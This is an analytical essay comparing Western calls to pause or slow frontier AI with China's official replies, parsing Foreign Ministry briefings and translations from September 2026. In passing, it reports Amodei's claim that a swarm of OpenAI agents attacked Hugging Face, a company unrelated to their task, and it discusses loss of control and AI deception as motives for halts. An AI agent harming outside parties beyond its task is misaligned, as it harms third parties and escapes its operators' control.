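# China's official position on a global AI pause, compared with Western calls for a halt

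## What calls for an AI halt ask, and who speaks for China

In the West, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have since March 2023 asked developers or governments to stop or slow work on the most capable AI systems. Their demands range from a six-month pause in training to a ban on superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry about misuse, mass unemployment and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

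No such demand can get far without China, because most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) comes from the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expected the next developer to catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere.

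The Chinese government has its own programme for governing AI internationally. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, on 18 October 2023. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. When the head of an American AI company called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fearmongering", NDTV Profit reported. Whether this warning amounted to rejecting a halt depends on what Western advocates are asking for, which varies widely, and on which Chinese speakers can commit the state.

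### Five kinds of restriction

A *pause* is a temporary stop to the training of AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. The standard example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

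A *moratorium* is a pause that governments impose and that legally binds every developer within its scope. The same letter calls for one as a fallback if the laboratories could not quickly enact a voluntary pause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium without a voluntary pause first. Its draft treaty borrows some principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

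A *prohibition* is a ban on building a class of system, either with no end date or with conditions for lifting it. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, quoted in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for one. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Unlike a six-month pause, which expires by itself, a prohibition puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build.

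Under a *conditional halt*, developers agree in advance to stop if a named danger sign appears or a named threshold is crossed. *Coordinated Pausing* describes such a scheme for frontier developers, who would test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if they found any, and resume only when they met certain safety thresholds. Its four versions range from one enforced only by public pressure to one in which the law requires both the tests and the pause.

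A *slowdown*, or pacing, means developing AI more slowly without stopping. Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

*Halt* is used here as the general word for a pause, moratorium or prohibition, but people mix these words up. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* carried the Statement on Superintelligence under a headline about a "moratorium". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a note from a Shanghai research centre, describes Anthropic as calling for a pause, when the company had asked for the ability to pause. This confusion can mislead anyone reading Beijing's replies, because a Chinese official who dismisses one of the five proposals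 has not dismissed the other four.

### Six proposals from the West

The two Future of Life Institute texts are mass petitions. The 2023 letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May that year, and the 2025 statement passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long halt.

The remaining three came from inside the industry in 2026. Anthropic released *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in June. Employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. It had 1,324 signatories when Simon Willison described it on his blog, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei's essay followed in September.

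| Proposal | What stops or slows | What starts and ends it | Length | Who checks | What it asks of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023: pause, with a moratorium as fallback | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Starts at once; ends after the agreed period | At least six months | No named body; the pause must be verifiable | Does not name China; wants "all key actors" in |
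| Future of Life Institute, October 2025: prohibition | Development of superintelligence | No trigger; ends on scientific consensus and public support | Open | No one named | Does not name China |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025: prohibition by treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research toward superintelligence | Starts with the agreement; ends when alignment methods have a long record of success and other risks are under control | Possibly decades | Coalition inspectors, plus independent American and Chinese checks | Lead the coalition jointly with the United States and admit inspectors |
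| Anthropic, June 2026: option of a slowdown or pause | Frontier AI development | Open | "Temporary", with no figure | Developers check one another through systems that do not exist yet | Laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026: capacity for a slowdown | Nothing yet | None set | None set | Tools still to develop | A place in an international effort that Washington would support |
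| Amodei, September 2026: slowdown | The rate at which AI capabilities improve | Starts with Anthropic's own commitment; no fixed end | He hopes to gain a year or two | Outside evaluators who work inside the companies | Coordinate on safety while export controls stay in force |

### The petitions of 2023 and 2025

The 2023 letter set its limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a phrase nobody could define exactly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. The six-month pause would have left existing models on the market and allowed most AI research to continue. During that time, laboratories and independent experts would have written shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The institute's staff acknowledged that broader governance work would take longer than six months.

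They also responded to the objection that a pause would let other countries catch up, saying that six months was too short for that. This may have been right in 2023. But if Scher and colleagues are right about the American lead in 2025, a six-month pause that year without Chinese laboratories would have erased the whole lead, and the argument now works only if China joins the pause.

Amodei has a different objection to the 2023 proposal. He thinks it made little sense at the time because models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, which is why he now wants the extra time.

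The Statement on Superintelligence is a single sentence. An accompanying paragraph, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Mowshowitz also reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The statement is easy to sign because it is so short, but it leaves negotiators nearly everything to settle, including who would certify a scientific consensus and whether "the public" means Americans, Chinese or everyone.

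### How a treaty would work

Scher and colleagues describe how a halt would work, which the petitions do not. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, which other states could join later. The coalition would measure training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. It would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. People could keep using existing models.

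The upper limit is low enough that a new model on the scale of one DeepSeek had already released would be illegal. The draft estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. The drafters defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that a limit set too high could do enormous harm.

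A cap on computation becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The plan's upper threshold is 100 times its lower one, so in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), developers could match a model at today's upper limit while staying below the lower threshold, where inspectors would not see them. A single invention could shorten that time. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a ban on research that advances toward superintelligence, which they call a controversial part of the plan. The ban would exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

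To enforce this, the coalition would have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. The drafters think voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each of the two powers would assume that the other was hiding chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility (the H100 is a data-centre chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips, at least until engineers had built tamper-resistant controls into the hardware. The research ban would be enforced through interviews and intelligence work among the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. States that broke the rules or stayed outside the coalition would face export controls and sanctions, followed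 by other, unspecified means of disruption.

The restrictions would last until alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a years-long record of success. The drafters list strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project as other possible conditions, and leaders could add more, such as one on unemployment.

China would be a founding leader of the coalition, and the United States would lose its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues count among the drawbacks of their plan. In return, China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres and accept a limit below what its companies have already reached. Scher and colleagues did not expect the American or Chinese government to agree to a halt soon, because they judged that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough about superintelligence. They therefore also sketched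 a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

### The ability to stop

The industry's 2026 texts ask for much less. Anthropic is concerned about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expects that it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It left open what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would adjudicate.

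Anthropic is more pessimistic than MIRI about verification. Favaro and Clark point out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever cheats could gain the lead. Scher and colleagues call verification practical, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The two views overlap. A determined search can find a large stock of chips, but it is hard to tell from outside what they are computing, which is why MIRI wants inspectors in the building. They disagree mainly about time. Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control regimes needed decades to build infrastructure and trust, and doubts that the world has that long.

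The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks one government, the United States, to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, though the OpenAI statement he quotes puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Fortune (2026) contrasted the letter with the old belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and reported that some experts favour a deal similar to nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual limits.

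### A slowdown joined to a lead over China

Amodei gave two reasons for going further than the July letter. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

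*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, identifies four ascending levels of coordination with China in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei considers an agreement on a full pause unlikely. He was blunter in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

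Amodei pairs the slowdown with a policy of staying ahead. TechRadar quotes the key line, that democracies should keep their "AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that they have room to pace development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei backs restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's). In the November sequel, he summed up the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic also takes this position as a company. In a separate paper on the state of AI in 2028, it argued that democracies must lead in AI and credited export controls with defending the American and allied advantage in computing power.

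The reasoning is coherent, but it assumes that China will not slow down. If democracies are some months ahead, they can spend those months on safety without losing first place, and every chip kept from China gives them more time. If China might slow down, however, the controls weaken its reason to do so, because an agreement to go slowly while America leads would preserve that lead.

The New Indian Express column makes a related criticism, citing a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The model has four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's prize, the uncertainty about that prize, and the harm from losing control. The columnist places Amodei's essay in the last case.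 The column reports that in the model, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that a chip shortage does not end it. The model is too simple to represent Washington and Beijing well, but the columnist is right about how the essay divides its space. It has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

### No government among the authors

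All six texts come from private people and organisations. Neither the texts nor the press reports on them mention a Western government that has proposed a halt. A ministry or parliament somewhere may have done so, but the American government, whose agreement all these plans need, has not. The New Indian Express reported that President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay.

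Western governments have signed milder statements. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, thirty countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI should be safe and that its international risks call for cooperation. No Western government appears to have offered China a halt, so comparing China's position with Western calls for one means comparing a state's policy with demands that private groups have made of states, mostly their own.

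### Whose words count in Beijing

Collections of Chinese statements on AI risk tend to put speakers with very different levels of authority side by side. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo by advocates of a halt, for example, gives the president, an ambassador and a university scholar a bullet point each. The order below ranks speakers by authority. It is a rule of thumb based on the structure of the Chinese state, in which the Party leads and the government carries out its decisions.

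1. Xi Jinping's speeches and personal agreements. In November 2024 he and President Biden agreed that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. No lower official can contradict such a commitment.
2. Documents of the Party's Central Committee. The report of its July 2024 meeting listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters and called for the monitoring of AI safety, for the first time according to *The Economist*, which MIRI quotes.
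3. The premier, the vice-premiers and the white papers of the State Council, China's cabinet. A white paper gives a position that the ministries share. Speeches at this level set direction, as when Premier Li Qiang asked in July 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible".
4. Written documents from ministries and regulators. The Foreign Ministry published the text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which ranks higher than an ordinary ministry paper because Xi announced it.
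5. Ambassadors to the United Nations, who speak on instructions from the capital. Zhang Jun told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".
6. Foreign Ministry spokespersons. They give the government's current line in reply to journalists, usually in a few sentences, and seldom announce new policy.
7. State media. A commentary in the *Global Times* shows what the authorities are content to see in print. It does not bind them.
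8. Scholars and research institutes, including those that advise the government. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 pause letter, and he did so for himself.

Yi Zeng also briefed the Security Council in July 2023 and warned of human extinction, but he spoke as an invited expert, not as China's envoy.

Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi had called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", which would mean that China's highest authority had personally rejected a slowdown. NDTV Profit attributes the phrase to the *Global Times*, which is more plausible because the longer quotation that Alberto prints right after it also comes from that newspaper. If NDTV Profit is right, the rejection came from a commentator rather than from Xi.

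China would count as endorsing a halt if it accepted, in a written ministry statement or at a higher level, that developers, including Chinese ones, must stop training or building some class of system. Conditional acceptance, such as "We will stop if the Americans verifiably stop", would qualify, and it would match what Anthropic has said about itself. Calls for global rules would not qualify, because they set no limit on training. Neither would Zhang Jun's stop button, which presupposes an existing system. None of the official statements in MIRI's memo meets this standard, although its compilers were looking for encouraging ones. A spokesperson's complaint about fearmongering also does not show that Beijing would refuse a halt on equal terms, because it was made in reply to a plan that kept export controls on China.

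## Beijing's direct answers to calls for a slowdown

On 14 and 15 September 2026, reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about American calls to slow AI development. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown on either day. Several news outlets nevertheless reported a rejection, based on his three-sentence answer on 14 September.

### Two openings earlier that summer

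Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, took a question on AI on 5 June, in the same month that Anthropic proposed the option of a slowdown or pause. According to *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, she said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not slide into an arena of confrontation. She called it a new challenge for humanity to face together and looked ahead to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Xinhua describes the question only as related to AI, so Mao may not have had Anthropic in mind.

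Lin Jian, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, summed up the Shanghai conference on 20 July after a Chinese reporter asked him about the view that China was "breaking Western technological monopoly". *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* quotes him as saying that AI was evolving faster, with immense opportunities as well as risks, and that its governance had reached "a critical juncture". He then listed five outcomes: a direction for global governance set by Xi's speech, help for poorer countries, the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a chair's statement, and a round of forums and business talks. None of them limits the pace of development. Lin treated the acceleration as a reason for more governance and wider access, as Guo would in September.

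We can infer little about Beijing's position on a halt from either answer, because Lin's questioner did not ask about one and Mao's may not have. The September questions were much more direct.

### The reply of 14 September

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed with it over the weekend. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was already quarrelling with Beijing. The week before, a reporter had asked Mao Ning about an Anthropic security report, in which the company described stopping several attempts by Beijing-linked actors to use its Claude models. Mao replied that she did not know the details and that China opposed smears, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, a Bosnian version of a Forbes report. American security agencies had also accused Chinese developers of copying the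 capabilities of American models, including Claude.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, published by China's Foreign Ministry, includes the full text of a question from Reuters. The reporter said that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called on AI companies to slow down frontier development, and that Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. The reporter then asked for the ministry's comment.

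Guo called AI "a consequential technology for the wellbeing of all humanity" and said all parties should jointly promote its "open and inclusive development". In his final sentence, which made the news, he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only "hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" and serve no one's interest. His answer, 47 words long in English, named no person, company or country and did not mention speed.

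"Confrontation and vicious competition" clearly fits the half of the question about China as a danger. "Fear-mongering" could fit either half, since it might mean frightening Americans about China or frightening everyone about AI. Guo would have been attacking the case for a slowdown only in the second sense.

Chinese state media edited the question in different ways, so their reports did not settle the matter. 曹 and 吴 (2026), in *外交部回应马斯克等人涉华言论*, reported for Xinhua in Chinese that the question concerned calls by Altman and Musk to "slow" AI. They left out Amodei and his argument about China, although the headline describes a response to "remarks concerning China". For the state broadcaster CCTV, 朱 and 王 (2026), in *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, described a question about American AI companies calling China's AI development a threat to the United States. Their report did not mention that the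 same people had proposed slowing down.

### "Fear-mongering" or "threat narratives"

In Chinese, Guo objected to 散播各种威胁叙事, literally "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), published on the afternoon of the briefing, translated this as "fear-mongering". The ministry used the same word in its English transcript that evening, and Xinhua then issued a new version that follows the transcript, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Global Times, a state newspaper, translated the phrase more literally. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reproduces the ministry's Chinese text in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026).

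| Version | Time shown | What Guo objected to | Kind of competition | Effect on global AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 曹 and 吴, Xinhua, Chinese | 14 Sept, 16:10 | Spreading all kinds of threat narratives | Malicious (恶意) | Disrupts the process |
| 朱 and 王, CCTV, Chinese | 14 Sept, 16:38 | Spreading all kinds of threat narratives | Malicious (恶意) | Disrupts the process |
| Xinhua, first English version | 14 Sept, 16:43 | Fear-mongering | Vicious | Disrupts the process |
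| China's Foreign Ministry, English | 14 Sept, 21:37 | Fear-mongering | Vicious | Hampers efforts toward sound governance |
| Xinhua, second English version | 14 Sept, 22:33 | Fear-mongering | Vicious | Hampers efforts toward sound governance |
| Global Times, English | 14 Sept, no hour | Spreading threat narratives | Malicious | Disrupts governance |
| 观察者网, ministry's text, Chinese | 15 Sept, 18:51 | Spreading all kinds of threat narratives | Vicious (恶性) | Disrupts the process |

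Some of these differences are already in the Chinese texts. The reporters' versions have 恶意 ("malicious"), so the Global Times's "malicious" is a fair translation, but the ministry's text has 恶性 ("vicious"). Either the reporters misheard a syllable or the ministry's staff edited the sentence afterwards.

The difference between "threat narratives" and "fear-mongering" matters more. A threat narrative casts someone or something as a threat, and Reuters had just told Guo that Amodei cast China as one. On that reading, Guo was complaining about the treatment of China, not commenting on whether AI is dangerous. In English, "fear-mongering" means exaggerating a danger, and a reader who knows Amodei for his warnings about AI will naturally connect the word with those warnings. Even in Chinese, the words "all kinds of" leave some room for a wider meaning that includes warnings about AI, but the narrower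 one is more likely because Guo himself talked about AI getting out of control the next day.

The ministry, not Western journalists, chose the word "fear-mongering" for its foreign readers, or at least accepted it from Xinhua. It had several hours to choose a different word.

The English transcript also uses the word "development" differently from the Chinese. In the English, all parties promote the "development of AI", which sounds like a reply to calls for less of it. In the Chinese, they promote AI that is open, inclusive, beneficial to all and directed toward good. The Chinese word for development appears only in the sentence before, where Guo said that AI's development concerns the well-being of humanity. The English phrase is therefore poor evidence that he rejected a slowdown.

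### The reply of 15 September

Bloomberg asked China's Foreign Ministry to "clarify and elaborate" on its response to the American calls for a slowdown. It also asked how China assessed the risks of AI, including its use to make biological weapons. The question came in after the briefing, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*. Officials therefore probably had time to draft the answer, which is far longer than Monday's and contains no insults.

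Guo first said that the ministry had noted recent remarks by some in the American AI industry, but he did not elaborate. He came closest to discussing pace in his next sentence. In Chinese, he said that the faster AI technology advances, the more firmly people must set its direction, the more precisely they must gauge regulation, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. In the English transcript, he refers to AI developing "at an incredible speed" and to safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control".

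Amodei starts from the same observation but wants to slow capabilities so that safety work can catch up, whereas Guo wanted safety work to go faster. Guo took the speed of AI development as given and did not discuss whether governments or companies should change it. His position does not rule out a slowdown as one of the safeguards, but it gives no reason to expect one.

Guo then restated China's standing policy of putting equal emphasis on development and security. He said China takes seriously both the risks inherent in AI and those from its use, and is improving its laws, ethical rules and standards to prevent misuse. He pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. He did not mention biological weapons, although Bloomberg had asked about them specifically.

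The last part of the reply concerned who should make the rules. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports Guo as saying that no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own. The Chinese text is slightly softer and broader, saying that relying only on 个别 ("individual" or "certain") countries or companies will hardly produce a workable solution. Guo wanted all countries to take part in a broadly agreed framework, with the United Nations as the main channel.

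Most of the Western proposals would not meet Guo's condition about procedure. Amodei would turn to China last, and even the coalition that Scher and colleagues drafted starts with only two governments. A moratorium that all states negotiated at the United Nations would meet the condition, but Guo did not say that China would sign one. The condition is also convenient for Beijing, because insisting on everyone's agreement usually lets a government delay acting.

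### "China rejects"

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) appeared on Semafor on the evening of 14 September, Beijing time, nearly a day before the longer reply. Forbes BiH also ran a headline that China was rejecting the calls, but reported in the article that Guo did not directly comment on the proposals to slow the pace. The English headline of the same story was milder: China "pushes back against AI slowdown talks".

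Guo's briefings show how the ministry explicitly rejects a position. On 15 September, a reporter asked him about a Philippine statement on the South China Sea. He called the 2016 arbitration award illegal, null and void, and said of the Philippine law on maritime zones that China "firmly opposes it and will never accept it". The ministry used no such language about slowing AI that day or the day before, even though Bloomberg had invited it to be clearer.

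The headlines still have some support. Guo had two chances to say that China favored a slowdown and took neither. On Monday he had also described Xi's proposals to that weekend's summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies. The proposals include an open-source AI community led by China. Sharing AI models more widely seems at odds with preparing for a slowdown, although a government could in principle share existing models and still limit the training of larger ones. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, took Guo's response as a sign that China and its AI industry would keep to their own approach, and reported that senior executives in Chinese AI have generally not argued for slowing down as a safety measure.

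China declined to endorse a slowdown, but reporting that it "rejects" one presents a forecast as a quotation, even if the forecast may turn out right. Guo had a reason to stay vague whatever his government thought. Xi and President Trump were due to meet on 24 September, with AI governance among the expected topics, and an official refusal ten days earlier would have given up something to bargain with.

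The Associated Press came closer to Amodei's words. In a report carried by Business Standard as *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), it wrote that the ministry "hit back" at his call to curb China's AI capabilities, which he had made while arguing for a global slowdown. Reuters had combined the curbs and the slowdown in one question.

The headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, makes a different mistake by attributing a newspaper's phrase to the Chinese government. Stan also reports that China's Commerce Ministry criticised Amodei's essay. According to the Associated Press, however, the ministry was responding to the American accusation about copied models. It called the accusation groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". If Stan is right, a second ministry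 attacked the essay, but because the essay defends export controls, attacking it does not amount to taking a position on a slowdown.

### The minister of state security

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine under the country's internet regulator. He outranks any spokesperson, and his ministry runs China's main civilian intelligence service. According to Rao, he named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The Associated Press quotes him calling for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks".

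Chen also wrote that some countries invoke national security and use their accumulated advantages in AI to restrict other states' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised a Washington Post report. He called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers.

Chen's article is very unlikely to be a response to the American slowdown initiative, although The Insider presents it as one. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) says the article was published on Saturday 12 September, the same day as Amodei's essay, and a minister's article for an official magazine would have been in preparation before then. Chen was writing about American export controls, which had been in place for years.

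This makes the article more useful as evidence, since it shows what a senior security official thought before anyone asked him to react to Amodei. Chen regarded AI as dangerous and wanted controls quickly. Western campaigners do not worry about the danger to the regime that he listed, and several of them might welcome it. The passages that news organisations quoted do not discuss the speed of development or a limit on training. They show that a senior Chinese official was alarmed and wanted the state to manage the risks itself.

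### The Global Times and the "Cold War playbook"

The Global Times criticized Amodei's essay in an editorial on 13 September, a day before Guo spoke. The newspaper said the essay might appear to be about global AI security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and in essence a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector. The Associated Press and Forbes both attribute these words to the newspaper, not to Xi.

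The newspaper's main argument, as Forbes BiH reports it, was that Amodei's plan would first choke China's development to widen the technological gap, and only then open conditional talks with Beijing about slowing down. According to Mint, the editorial also accused Amodei of wanting to exclude China from global AI governance, and warned that cutting China out of innovation would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control".

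The newspaper has a point about the order of steps, but Amodei gave a reason for that order, and the editorial, as press reports describe it, does not address his reason. He wrote that Beijing might end up with geopolitical dominance if the United States limited its own AI and China did not observe the same limits. The charge of exclusion is weaker, because Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

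In the quoted passages, the editorial objected to a slowdown that China would enter while behind and on American terms, not to slowing down as such. It treated loss of control as a real risk, if only to claim that excluding China would make it worse. This is weak evidence that Beijing would consider a slowdown on equal terms, because the newspaper does not speak for the government and had every reason to choose the objection that would sound most reasonable.

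Trump made the opposite accusation in a telephone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. He said that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to happen, and that these "could also be China", Mint reported. Few people in either capital had an interest in defending Amodei's plan, since a Beijing newspaper had presented it as a plot against China and Trump was suggesting that such criticism might help China.

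### The replies of 22 and 28 September

On 22 September, two days before the summit, Guo took two more questions that touched on AI, according to the Global Times. One concerned the economic and trade consultations between China and the United States and the AI topics the two sides had discussed. Guo said that China had already released information about the consultations and referred the reporter to "the competent authorities". Asked about AI governance, he said that China had repeatedly stated its position and had always believed all parties should promote "open and inclusive development" for the good of all. This is almost identical to his sentence of 14 September, but the newspaper's account does not include the earlier complaint about fear-mongering.

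By 28 September the summit had produced an agreement to set up a dialogue on AI, including a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A foreign reporter suggested to Guo that this looked more like the American approach than the Chinese one. The reporter said China had long favoured broad multilateral cooperation, with ethical rules and procedures to keep AI under human control, while Washington preferred narrower arrangements between particular parties on safety and early warnings. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position and whether a bilateral channel could serve as a framework for global governance.

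*中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通*, a report by the China Review News Agency in Hong Kong, gives Guo's answer. He said China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to stay in contact with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue and other channels. He described such contact as an important route to AI that benefits everyone and as part of a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

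He did not say whether the bilateral channel was enough, and neither he nor the reporter mentioned slowing down. But his answer qualified his 15 September remarks about the limits of what certain countries can achieve. Beijing was prepared to deal with Washington directly as long as the talks did not replace the United Nations. Reciprocity would be a harder condition for Amodei's plan to meet because the plan includes export controls.

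## The equal right to develop AI

When Guo spoke of "respect, fairness and reciprocity" in September 2026, he echoed a principle that China had put in writing three years earlier, that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. This principle conflicts with a global halt more directly than any other part of Chinese policy, because any halt would stop somebody from developing AI. The principle allows a halt that binds every country alike if "equal" means that no country has to accept tighter limits than another, but it rules out any halt if "equal" means that no country has to accept limits from outside.

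### The Initiative of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The full text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals, most of which have little to do with a halt. Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the United Nations asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

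| | What China proposes | Bearing on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put people first, and use AI for sustainable development | Takes further development for granted |
| 2 | Obey other countries' laws when supplying them with AI; do not interfere in their affairs | Foreign suppliers would have to respect a national ban |
| 3 | Develop AI for good, fight its misuse, and be prudent with military AI | Asks for restraint in military AI only |
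| 4 | Equal rights to develop and use AI; open-source sharing; no exclusive groups, technological monopolies or unilateral coercion | Rules out unequal limits, and perhaps all limits |
| 5 | Test systems by level of risk, manage them in tiers, and keep them under human control | Could support a conditional halt, but sets no threshold and no duty to stop |
| 6 | Protect privacy and data | None |
| 7 | Avoid bias and discrimination | None |
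| 8 | Set up ethical review and accountability | Reviewers could block single projects |
| 9 | Decide by consensus, move gradually, and respect national differences | Lets one objector block a halt |
| 10 | Use AI to prevent AI risks | Favours further development |
| 11 | Give developing countries a greater voice, equal rules and assistance; discuss a UN institution | "Equal rules" leaves room for a common limit |

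In the fourth and most important proposal, China calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It mentions social systems to oppose plans that treat democracies and autocracies differently, as Amodei's would three years later.

In the same paragraph, China calls on countries to share AI knowledge and to release AI technologies "under open-source terms". Open release is hard to combine with a halt because a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back, and other people can train the model further on their own computers. Sharing knowledge also conflicts with the ban on research toward superintelligence that Scher and colleagues wanted, which would make it illegal to pursue some knowledge about AI.

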